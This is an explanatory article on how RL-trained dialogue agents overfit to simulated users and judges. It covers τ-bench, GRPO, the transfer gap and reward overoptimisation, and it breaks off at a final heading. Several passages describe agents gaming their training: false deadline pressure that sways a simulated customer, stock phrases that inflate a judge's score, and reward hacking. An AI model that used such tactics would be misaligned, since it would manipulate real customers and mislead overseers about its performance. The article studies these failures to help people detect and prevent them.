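# Overfitting to a simulated user in reinforcement learning of dialogue agents

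## How dialogue agents are trained against simulated users

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person to get something done, such as rebooking a flight, settling a refund or agreeing a price. Most current agents are language models, and many developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent holds a large number of conversations, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. People cannot supply that many conversations, so another program, called a simulated user or simulator, usually takes the person's place. An agent can overfit to the simulated user, meaning that it comes to suit the simulator better than it suits real people.

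### One dialogue with a simulated airline customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. In one example, a customer wants to change flights on a basic-economy ticket. The airline's rules forbid the change, so a competent agent refuses it and offers to cancel the reservation and book a new one. The benchmark's airline section has a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through thirteen software tools.

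Before the dialogue starts, the simulator receives a written instruction, hidden from the agent, that specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. One instruction from the benchmark's retail section describes a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves the most money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer, in turn, cannot see the agent's tool calls or their results.

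The dialogue opens with the customer's request. The agent then either calls a tool, for example to look up the reservation, or sends a message. The language model that plays the customer generates each reply from the messages so far and its hidden instruction. The dialogue continues until the simulator emits a stop marker or the dialogue reaches a length limit, which Yao and colleagues set at 30 agent actions. A short program then compares the final database with the single outcome that the task's author marked as correct, and checks that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

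In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) used a test for dialogue agents to train one. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, played the customer. The agent attempted each task in four separate dialogues, and the learning algorithm used the scores to adjust the agent's weights before the next batch of tasks.

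The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next utterance or action. In a language model, the weights determine it. The *return* is the total reward from one dialogue, which is 1 or 0 here because the only reward comes at the end. The *training return* is the average return against the simulator used in training. A model is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while the agent trains, as the simulator's usually do.

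Developers save many copies of the policy during training, called *checkpoints*, and have to pick one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) scored the policy every 20 steps on separate validation conversations and took the checkpoint with the highest reward at the point where the curve flattened. Where *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected checkpoints, it also used separate validation tasks, but the simulated customer behaved exactly as it had in training.

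### From four scores to an update

Almost any dialogue would earn a return of 1 on an easy task, so the algorithm has to compare each return with what the policy usually earns on that task. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network, similar in size to the policy, to predict the expected return. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the second network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory saved as one of GRPO's advantages.

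Suppose the airline agent attempts the basic-economy task four times:

| Dialogue | What the agent did | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refused the change, cancelled and rebooked correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Changed the flight against the rules | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Refused the change and offered nothing else | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Cancelled, then booked the wrong date | 0 | −0.58 |

The *advantage* is the return minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so dialogue A has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then makes the agent's words and tool calls in A more probable and those in B, C and D less probable. If two dialogues had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the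 update reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

If all four attempts in a group succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Chen, Niu and colleagues, who trained a business agent that Salesforce has deployed, discard such groups and sample more until the batch is full (*Salesforce Koa*, 2026).

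Standard GRPO gives every turn of a dialogue the same advantage. In dialogue A, the greeting gets as much credit as the decision to refuse the change. Bao and colleagues give the example of a turn that asks for a missing date and a turn that repeats a failed search, which get the same credit. Useless turns should appear as often in failures as in successes, so their credit should roughly cancel out, though this can take many dialogues. Several variants, including the one Modecrua and colleagues used, therefore compute a separate advantage for each turn. In all of them, the customer's words serve only as context, and the update changes the probabilities of the agent's output.

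The comparison is fair only if the four attempts are equally difficult. Suh and colleagues gave their simulated users different personas, and an impatient user tends to produce lower scores than an easy-going one. Mixing the two in one group would have rewarded the agent for being assigned an easy-going user, so they gave every dialogue within a group the same persona and varied it only between groups.

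Clipping is one of two limits on the size of each update. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the dialogue. Suh and colleagues clip this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token from a successful dialogue has become 20 per cent more probable, raising its probability further does not improve the objective on that batch.

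The second limit, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, applies over the whole run. It penalizes the policy for moving its token probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. If the token's probability has not changed, r = 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, then r = 0.625 and the penalty is about 0.095. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient and subtracts it from the objective, so moving away from the reference model improves the objective only when the gain in return exceeds the scaled penalty.

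How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on its coefficient, which varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Modecrua and colleagues tried values from 0.04 to 0.2, and Suh and colleagues used 0.001. Chen and colleagues left the penalty out.

### The user as the environment's transition rule

Reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as the environment. The environment is in some state, the agent acts, and a transition rule determines the next state. In a dialogue, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the agent's next message.

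The state oₜ is the conversation up to and including the user's t-th message, and aₜ is the agent's answer. The next state, oₜ₊₁, consists of oₜ, aₜ and the user's next message. Only that message is uncertain once the agent has answered, so Suh and colleagues describe the user, human or simulated, as the environment's transition function. Tools add a second transition rule. In *τ-bench*, tool calls change the database deterministically through fixed program code, whereas the customer's reply is sampled from a language model.

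The idea extends beyond customer service. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict how a textual environment will respond to an action. These responses include user replies, webpages and terminal output.

Replacing one simulator with another therefore changes the environment, even if the tasks, tools and scoring stay the same. If a simulated customer always accepts the first offer to cancel and rebook, the policy never encounters a refusal of that offer, so training gives it no incentive to prepare a second one.

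### Why developers simulate users, and how

Recorded conversations are a limited alternative to simulation because a recording cannot respond when the agent says something the original speaker did not. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, add that the annotated collections of their day were far too small to cover the possible dialogues, and that the best strategy might not occur in a fixed collection of any size. Live users can respond, but an agent learning from scratch needs too many of them. One training run by Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 conversations in roughly three days. Simulation also spares people from dealing with an agent that still performs poorly.

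The oldest simulators run on hand-written rules. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes one for booking cinema tickets. The simulator starts each dialogue by sampling a goal, which lists what the customer already knows (the film, the date, the number of people) and what the customer needs to find out. It keeps the customer consistent with an *agenda*, a stack of things still to say, adding and removing items as the conversation proceeds. The simulator chooses abstract acts such as "request" or "inform", and a separate component turns them into sentences. It can also corrupt some of these acts at random, to imitate an agent's errors in understanding the user. The main drawback is that someone who knows the domain has to write the rules, and a new domain needs new ones.

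Other developers train the simulated user on dialogue logs. Schatzmann and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers first fit a statistical model to what users said in each context, then freeze it and train the agent against it. The first such models predicted the user's next act from the system's last act alone, so they could not keep track of the user's goal. The current version is a fine-tuned simulator, a language model trained further on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues made theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The simulator learned to produce the user's next message from the user's overall intent and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation at the right point. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model took a modest 120 GPU-hours, but the logs are harder to get, and a company with a new product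 may not have any.

The most common choice now is a role-played simulator, a general language model prompted to act as a user. It needs no logs or hand-written dialogue rules. Using a prompt from earlier work, Suh and colleagues instruct the model to stay in character, to be vague at first so that the agent has to ask questions, and to make occasional spelling mistakes. Developers can add realism with little effort by supplying a real person's opening message or a persona.

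They pay for computation instead. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the customer in 2024, the customer's side of a retail dialogue cost $0.23, compared with $0.38 for the agent's. At that price, simulating the customer in 100,000 dialogues would cost about $23,000. Recent projects tend to run open-weight models on their own hardware, but the simulated user and the scoring models can still take up most of it. In a training run by Suh and colleagues, two of the eight GPUs trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user and four ran the models that scored the conversations.

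### Cooperative users and opponents

The simulated users described so far are cooperative, meaning they succeed when the agent does. The airline customer wants a valid booking, and the agent's reward depends on producing one. A cooperative user can still be difficult. In one airline task that Modecrua and colleagues discuss, the customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. Bao and colleagues made a cooperative customer harder to serve by replacing random sentences in its replies with an "inaudible" marker, so the agent missed details that the customer treated as already given.

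A simulated opponent has goals that conflict with the agent's. If the agent sells a used car and the simulator plays a buyer with a secret maximum price, the buyer pays for every extra pound the agent obtains. The training loop is the same, and the opponent's reply still determines the next state. But the agent's return now depends directly on how readily the opponent concedes, and a frozen opponent concedes under the same conditions at the end of training as at the start.

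### Rewards by rule and rewards by judge

The simulated user takes part in the dialogue, and the *judge* scores it. The judge may be a fixed rule or a language model, and developers can change either the judge or the simulated user without changing the other.

Rule-based rewards suit tasks whose results can be checked, as *τ-bench* does by comparing databases. They are fast and consistent, but they measure only what their author wrote down. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the airline's or shop's policy by not asking the customer to confirm, yet still receive the full reward if the final database is correct. Rules can also penalize correct behavior. In the cinema simulator of Li and colleagues, a dialogue counts as a failure if nobody books a ticket, even when the agent correctly reports that no showing fits the customer's wishes.

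Open-ended tasks, such as helping with a cover letter, can't be scored by comparing databases, so Suh and colleagues used two language models as judges. Each judge rated the conversation's helpfulness with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges could read the user's underlying intent, which the assistant had to work out from the conversation.

Chen and colleagues used both methods for the Salesforce agent. In one training environment without a simulated customer, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the agent's actions leave the records in the required state and 0 otherwise. In the customer-service environments, a judge marks each question on a numbered list of the customer's questions as resolved or unresolved, so an agent that resolves three out of four receives a reward of 0.75. A fixed rule reduces the reward to zero if the agent makes the same tool call twice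 in a row. The judge in these environments is the same frozen 30-billion-parameter model that plays the customer, and it also generates the responses of tools that have no real system behind them.

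## What overfitting to a simulated user is, and what it is not

### The transfer gap

A trained agent has one average return against the simulator it trained with and another with the users it meets after release. The *transfer gap* is the difference between them:

Δ(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here π is the policy, J_train(π) is its training return, and J_deploy(π) is its average return with users from the population it will serve. An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks with a simulated customer and 70 per cent with real customers has a transfer gap of 20 points. The formula comes from *IB-RL*, in which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train agents for negotiation and telephone sales. They call the gap the "static-counterpart mismatch" because the agent's partner in training never changes. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take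 the same subtraction from robotics and apply it to language-model agents of every type.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the user only if the agent's weights, the mix of tasks, the tools and the scoring all stay the same. Developers can't measure J_deploy before release, so they estimate it with held-out simulators, which they did not use to train the agent or choose the checkpoint. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those simulators resemble real users.

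The gap is informative only alongside J_deploy, because an agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. An agent that performs at chance in both settings has a gap of zero, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, and a method can shrink the gap just by lowering the training score.

A gap between performance in simulation and in deployment is not always a fault. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) separate two aims that researchers often blur. Some researchers want to *solve* a simulator by finding the best possible policy for that one program, as AlphaGo's developers did for Go. They may run a thousand copies at once and rewind any of them to an earlier state. Others use the simulator as a *proxy* for learning in deployment, where the agent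 has a single environment, cannot rewind it, and every mistake it makes while learning counts. A run whose return peaks and then deteriorates can be a success for the first group, who keep the best checkpoint, and a failure for the second.

Most dialogue agents fit neither description exactly. They learn in simulation and then work with people, which Vandergrift and colleagues call sim-to-real and set aside as a separate case. GRPO's four attempts at the same task depend on rewinding the simulated customer, which is acceptable because only the finished policy has to work with people. But the simulator is still a stand-in for those people, so fitting its peculiarities is a fault. It would not be a fault for a team that only wanted a high score on *τ-bench* and trained against the benchmark's own simulated customer, because J_train and J_deploy would then be the same quantity.

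### Three pairs of curves

Developers need both scores at successive checkpoints to tell how much of the gap came from training, which a single measurement does not show. The gap's growth since training began equals the gain against the training simulator minus the gain with other users, so it is the part of the improvement that did not carry over to those users.

The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for one training curve and three held-out curves that could accompany it.

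| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 40 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Held-out users: constant gap | 30 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Held-out users: widening gap | 30 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Held-out users: held-out decline | 30 | 42 | 38 | 25 |

With a constant gap, the two curves rise in parallel. The 10-point difference existed before the agent learned anything from the simulator, and all 40 points of improvement carry over to the held-out curve. With a widening gap, both curves rise, but the held-out curve rises more slowly. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, and half of the improvement carries over. In a *held-out decline*, the held-out curve starts to fall while the training curve keeps rising or stays level.

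The gap widens in both of the last two rows. Step 300 is still the best checkpoint for users in the third row, but in the fourth the best is step 100, and further training made the agent worse for them. Someone who saw only the training curve would pick step 300 in every row.

An agent has overfitted to its simulated user if the gap between its performance with that simulator and with held-out users widened because its policy came to depend on how that particular simulator behaves. A constant gap is not overfitting. In the severe form, performance with held-out users declines, but even a decline may be specific to the held-out simulator used to measure it. Wang and colleagues trained a sales agent together with a simulated customer that was also learning, and the agent's success rate fell against an older, fixed version of the customer. The finished agent still outperformed the agents they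 had trained conventionally when tested with a held-out customer.

### The gap as a covariance

Wang and colleagues also show what a gap consists of. The probability of a whole dialogue is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given the conversation so far. Let S be the simulator's probability for a user message, H the corresponding probability for real users, and τ a complete dialogue:

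P_sim(τ) = (product of the agent's probabilities) × (product of S over the user's messages)

P_real(τ) = (product of the agent's probabilities) × (product of H over the user's messages)

The ratio w(τ) is the probability of dialogue τ with real users divided by its probability with the simulator. The same policy generates the agent's messages in both cases, so its probabilities cancel, and w depends only on the probabilities of the user's messages. A dialogue with w = 4 is four times as common with real users as with the simulator. Real users differ from one another, so Wang and colleagues calculate w for each user and average the results.

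Averaged over simulated dialogues, w equals 1, because weighting P_real/P_sim by P_sim leaves P_real, which sums to 1 over all dialogues. By the same cancellation, the average of return times w over simulated dialogues is J_deploy. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the return R and w, that is J_deploy − J_train × 1, so

Δ = −Cov(R, w)

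The gap is positive when dialogues that earn a high return in simulation tend to be less likely with real users than with the simulated user.

In the airline example, suppose simulated customers accept the offer to cancel and rebook 90 per cent of the time, and real customers 60 per cent. The agent has no second offer, so its return is 1 if the customer accepts and 0 if the customer objects. The ratio w is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for acceptance and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for objection, and its average is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The average of R times w is 0.6 and the average return is 0.9, so the covariance is −0.3 and the gap is 0.3.

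If the agent learns a second offer that wins over half of the customers who object, its return rises to 0.95 in simulation and 0.8 with real customers, and the gap halves to 0.15. If the second offer wins over all of them, the gap disappears, even though the simulated customers are no more realistic than before. A difference between the simulator and real people produces a gap only if it affects the agent's success.

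The formula has a condition: the simulator must be able to produce everything that real users say to the agent. Suppose the simulated customer always accepts. Every simulated dialogue then has a return of 1 and w = 0.6, so the covariance is zero, yet the agent still fails with the 40 per cent of real customers who object and the true gap is 0.4. The average of w is now 0.6 instead of 1, and the missing 0.4 is the share of real dialogues that the simulator never generates. Writing m for the average of w and R_out for the agent's average return in those missing dialogues, the full expression is

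Δ = −Cov(R, w) + (1 − m) × (J_train − R_out)

which here gives 0 + 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4. Training provides no information about R_out.

The appendix to *IB-RL* reverses this condition, requiring real users to be able to say everything that the simulator says. The simulated customer who always accepts meets that requirement, since real customers sometimes accept too, but the formula still fails. The error doesn't affect the definition of the gap or the paper's measurements, which compare scores directly.

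A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible reply some probability, so the condition usually holds in theory. In practice, a reply with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not occur in a training run of 100,000 conversations. Robotics engineers address the same problem by randomly varying the friction, masses and sensor noise in their simulators. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the purpose as making the real environment less likely to fall outside the range that training covers. The covariance explains the gap but can't be used to measure it, because nobody can calculate H for real people.

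### Exploiting the judge

An agent can also raise its training return by exploiting the judge that assigns the reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses *dynamics generalisation* to mean coping with a change in the transition rule alone, and *task generalisation* to mean coping with a change in the reward alone. In a dialogue, the first is a change of user and the second a change of judge, so overfitting to a simulated user is a failure of dynamics generalisation. Liu and colleagues also separate transitions from rewards, but they put user queries in another category, what the agent observes. That category suits a customer's opening request better than the later replies, which depend on what the agent has said.

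Suh and colleagues also treat the two as separate risks, and mention that language-model judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Other work conflates them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) applies the term "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting a flawed reward, to agents that exploit a simulated user's tendency to agree with their mistakes. This usage makes some sense where the simulated user's approval is itself the reward, but it obscures the remedy, because a better judge does not fix a simulated user that gives in too easily.

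The two errors add up. If the judge's scores differ from the scores that the dialogues deserve, then

(judge's average score in simulation) − (deserved average with real users) = (judge's average error in simulation) + (transfer gap in deserved scores)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of the judge's part. A reward model is a network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people, and trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

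Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given d. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Because each of their tasks had one prompt and one answer, a simulated user cannot have caused the fall. But the curves look just like a held-out decline, so one cannot identify the cause from their shape alone.

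Gao and colleagues also work out the effect of random error in a reward model, assuming that its score equals an answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high-scoring answers then selects partly for noise that raised the score, and each extra point of score adds on average Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. If the variances are equal, that is half a point. The gap between score and quality therefore widens, but average quality never declines, so the decline they observed must come from noise that breaks these assumptions or from another type of error.

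In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later tested how much additional preference data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The rule may not carry over to reinforcement learning, since Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a policy.

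### Memorised tasks, collapsed training and harder users

Overfitting to a simulator is different from memorising the training tasks. If the same few hundred bookings recur, the policy can learn that a certain customer always takes the morning flight, and stop asking which flight they want. Such an agent does badly on new tasks even with the simulator it trained on, whereas an agent that has overfitted only to the simulator still does well on them. The separate validation tasks that Bao and colleagues used therefore guard against memorising, but not against overfitting to the simulated customer, who behaves the same way in validation as in training. In their negotiation experiments, Wang, Cai and colleagues scored every pairing on scenarios absent from training, so memorised scenarios cannot explain why one partner yields a higher score than another.

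Training can also break down. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three simple games and a simulated web shop. In two of the games, the return improved at first and later collapsed as the models' varied reasoning gave way to the same stock phrases. They call this pattern the "Echo Trap". Developers can notice it without a held-out user because the training return falls.

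Warning signs often appear before the average return collapses. In one run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice, the standard deviation of the returns dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best, and the average return collapsed at step 90. Spikes in the size of the gradient, which determines each update to the weights, marked the point after which recovery became unlikely. But in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the standard deviation and the average collapsed together near step 10.

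A subtler collapse appears in work by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, and take a stable value as a sign of health. Yet an agent's reasoning can vary between attempts at one task and still be interchangeable boilerplate across tasks. If X is the task and Z the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

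H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X), which the usual monitors track, measures how much the reasoning Z varies within a task X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much a reader could tell about the task from the reasoning alone. *RAGEN-2* uses the term "template collapse" for cases where the mutual information falls while the variety within each task stays high.

This can be detected by calculating how probable each piece of reasoning is under every task in the batch, then counting how often it is most probable under its true task. With 64 tasks, fully collapsed reasoning is matched to the true task 1.56 per cent of the time, which is the level of chance. Estimates of mutual information had a correlation of up to +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so mutual information is a better warning signal, though only a moderate one.

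Template collapse and overfitting to a simulated user can occur together, so how specific an agent's reasoning is to each customer is not enough to distinguish them. If a simulated customer accepts the same pitch whatever their circumstances, repeating that pitch maximises the training return, and the agent's reasoning may well become less specific to each customer. An agent can also respond closely to each customer's details and still rely on the simulator to concede too soon.

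Finally, the held-out user may be harder to deal with. In tests by Wang, Cai and colleagues, GLM-5.2, a general model that they had not trained to negotiate, reached agreement in 95.2 per cent of negotiations with a copy of itself and in 84.4 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A trained agent could show the same gap without having overfitted to either partner.

Subtracting the gap at step 0 removes a constant difference in difficulty, but not one that grows in proportion to the agent's skill. Suppose that 30 per cent of held-out customers hang up whatever the agent does, and the rest behave exactly like the simulator. An agent that improves from 40 to 80 per cent in simulation will improve from 28 to 56 per cent with the held-out customers. The gap doubles from 12 points to 24, even though everything the agent learned carried over. A widening gap is therefore evidence of overfitting, but not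 proof. A drop in the held-out score is harder to explain this way, because a better agent would not score lower with customers whose difficulty stays the same.

### Hard cases

Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 40 to 80 per cent with its own simulator and from 30 to 50 per cent with other users. If the gap is not explained by the other users being harder to serve, the agent has overfitted, but users are still better off on average than before training. The developer should release the later checkpoint and expect a success rate of 50 per cent rather than 80.

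If the held-out score stays at 30 per cent throughout, none of the gain carried over, but there is no decline either. The training was wasted, and the developer overestimates the success rate by 50 points. The average could also stay flat while performance changed, for example if success rose by 10 points with patient customers and fell by 10 with impatient ones, and the two groups were equally large.

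A third agent learns to close every conversation with "I'm glad we could resolve everything today", and a language-model judge gives it a higher score for doing so. If the same judge scores the held-out conversations, the bonus raises both the training and held-out scores, and the transfer gap doesn't change. Because the agent has exploited the judge, checking the database would expose the problem, but switching to a new simulated user would not.

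The same kind of phrase can influence the simulated user instead. For example, a simulated buyer might agree whenever the agent says that the offer ends today. The judge correctly records a sale, but if the phrase doesn't persuade real buyers, the agent has overfitted to its simulated user. In the Salesforce customer-service environments, where one frozen model plays both customer and judge, a single phrase could influence both roles, and the training return would show only the combined effect.

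## Why further training can raise return and lower real performance

Further training can push an agent into a held-out decline if three premises hold:

1. The simulator differs from real users somewhere the agent can reach.
2. In some of those places, behaviour that exploits the difference earns more than competent behaviour does.
3. Optimisation moves probability to whatever earns the highest measured return.

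There is a reasonable objection to each.

### Differences the agent can reach

Evidence suggests that a stronger language model is not necessarily a closer substitute for a real user. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and agents trained with a frozen 9-billion-parameter model built for that role. Across eight environments, the agents trained with the smaller model did better with all nine user models that were new to them. Those nine were also language models, so the result does not show which agents people would prefer. It is also evidence against the claim that training with a single frozen simulator must fail.

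Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model a better user simulator, because solving a problem well is different from reproducing the range of things people do. In the simulated negotiations of *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (2026), models that used their built-in reasoning tended to converge on outcomes that relied on authority. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained to think before replying could become more hesitant to criticise the assistant.

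A difference between simulated and real users affects training only if the agent encounters it. Suppose 2 per cent of the starting policy's dialogues contain a phrase that makes the simulated customer agree. With four attempts per task, the phrase occurs in 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 per cent of groups. If the attempt that contains the phrase succeeds and the other three fail, that attempt's advantage is +1.73, as in the airline example, and the phrase becomes more probable. If the starting policy almost never produces the phrase, it may not occur in training, in which case it isn't reinforced.

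A simulator fine-tuned on logs of real conversations has learned how users reply to the assistants in those logs. As training changes the policy, the agent produces conversations unlike the logged ones, and the simulator's replies become less reliable. Suh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach.

### Errors for and against the agent

A simulator can also underrate a good agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from shopping. Developers label each recorded conversation by its outcome, then train the simulator to write the shopper's messages for a given label. One item sells to 80 per cent of shoppers and another to 20 per cent. The recorded agent recommended each item half the time, so half the conversations carry the label "purchase". If the simulator receives that label in half its dialogues, it buys in half of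 them, whatever the agent recommends. An agent that always recommends the better-selling item would sell to 80 per cent of real shoppers, but its simulated success rate is 50 per cent.

A simulator's overestimates and underestimates may cancel out for an agent that does not learn. Suppose an agent has four ways of answering an objection, and each persuades half of real customers. The simulator overrates two of them by 20 percentage points and underrates the other two by 20. An agent that uses all four equally has a 50 per cent success rate both in simulation and with real customers. If training leads the agent to use only the two overrated answers, its simulated success rate rises to 70 per cent while its real rate stays at 50. The simulated rate rises because the underestimates no longer offset the overestimates.

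In 2016, Li and colleagues, who built the cinema-booking simulator, expected agents to learn the errors and loopholes of simulators trained on data, which would make the measured quality of a policy "misleadingly high". They considered simulators with hand-written rules safer.

Choosing among equally good answers widens the gap but does not make the agent worse for users. Real performance can fall only if some behaviour does better than the competent one in simulation but worse with people. Such a behaviour may not exist for a given simulator and task, and the policy may not find it if it does.

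### A worked example with three strategies

Suppose an airline agent has three ways to respond to a customer whose ticket cannot be changed. Strategy A explains the rule and offers to cancel and rebook. Strategy B makes the same offer but claims that it expires in two minutes. The simulated customer nearly always accepts under this pressure, but most real customers hang up. Strategy C gives a muddled answer that rarely works with simulated or real customers.

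| Strategy | Starting probability | Success with the simulator | Success with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: competent | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B: exploits the simulator | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C: poor | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training maximises the average success with the simulator minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the quantity

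success − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

to be the same for all three strategies. Each new probability is therefore proportional to

starting probability × exp(k × success with the simulator), where k = 1/β.

A larger k means a weaker penalty. It can also represent longer training. If each small update multiplies a strategy's probability by exp(a small number × success), many updates together have the same effect as a larger k.

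For k = 5, strategy A has a weight of 0.20 × e^3.5 = 6.62, B has 0.02 × e^4.75 = 2.31 and C has 0.78 × e^1 = 2.12. Dividing by their sum, 11.06, gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19. The training return is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.20, or 0.656 before rounding the probabilities. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

| k | A | B | C | Training return | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
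| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.315 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.656 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.830 | 0.346 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.934 | 0.135 |

Real success rises at first because the policy initially chooses C most of the time, and both other strategies beat C in simulation. A starts out ten times as likely as B, so it gains most of the probability that C loses. Between k = 0 and k = 5, A's probability rises by 0.40 and B's by 0.19. Replacing C with A adds 0.40 × (0.65 − 0.20) = 0.18 to real success, while replacing C with B subtracts 0.19 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.02.

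By k = 10, C has almost disappeared, so most of any further increase in B's probability has to come from A. Each point that moves from A to B raises the training return by 0.25 points and lowers real success by 0.55 points. At k = 20, the agent does worse with real users than it did before training, although its training return is the highest in the table.

The rate at which real success changes with k equals the covariance between simulated and real success across the strategies, weighted by their current probabilities. This rate is +0.033 at k = 0, +0.006 at k = 5 and −0.033 at k = 10. Training therefore helps real users as long as the strategies that do better in simulation also tend to do better with people. With the same simulator, this can be true for a weak policy and false for a stronger one.

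### Limits on the drift

Developers can limit the drift with a KL penalty or by stopping early, and both work in this example. Moving all the probability to B would produce a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02) = 3.9, compared with ln(1/0.20) = 1.6 for A. B overtakes A at k = 9.2, when the penalty becomes too weak for this difference to offset B's 25-point lead in simulation. This protection depends on the starting model rarely using the exploit. If it used B as often as A, B would be ahead for any k above zero.

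The best real success rate is 0.450, at about k = 5.4. Developers cannot find that point from the training return, which keeps rising beyond it. Changing the penalty moves the agent along the same path from C through A to B, but cannot take it to a policy that avoids B. This is consistent with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's observation that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Some projects don't use the penalty. For example, *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained customer-service agents on synthetic tasks, set its coefficient to zero.

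A policy can be unsound even when its KL divergence is stable. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how a policy can narrow to a few high-scoring outputs while its reward improves and its divergence levels off. For example, an agent that always used strategy B would have a constant divergence of 3.9.

Developers may be able to predict when an exploit will become dominant. *SimHack* (2026) fitted a model of the training process to reference runs and used it to forecast when reward hacking would do so under other training settings. Such a forecast needs a way to recognise the exploit, so it is less useful against exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

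### Predictable replies

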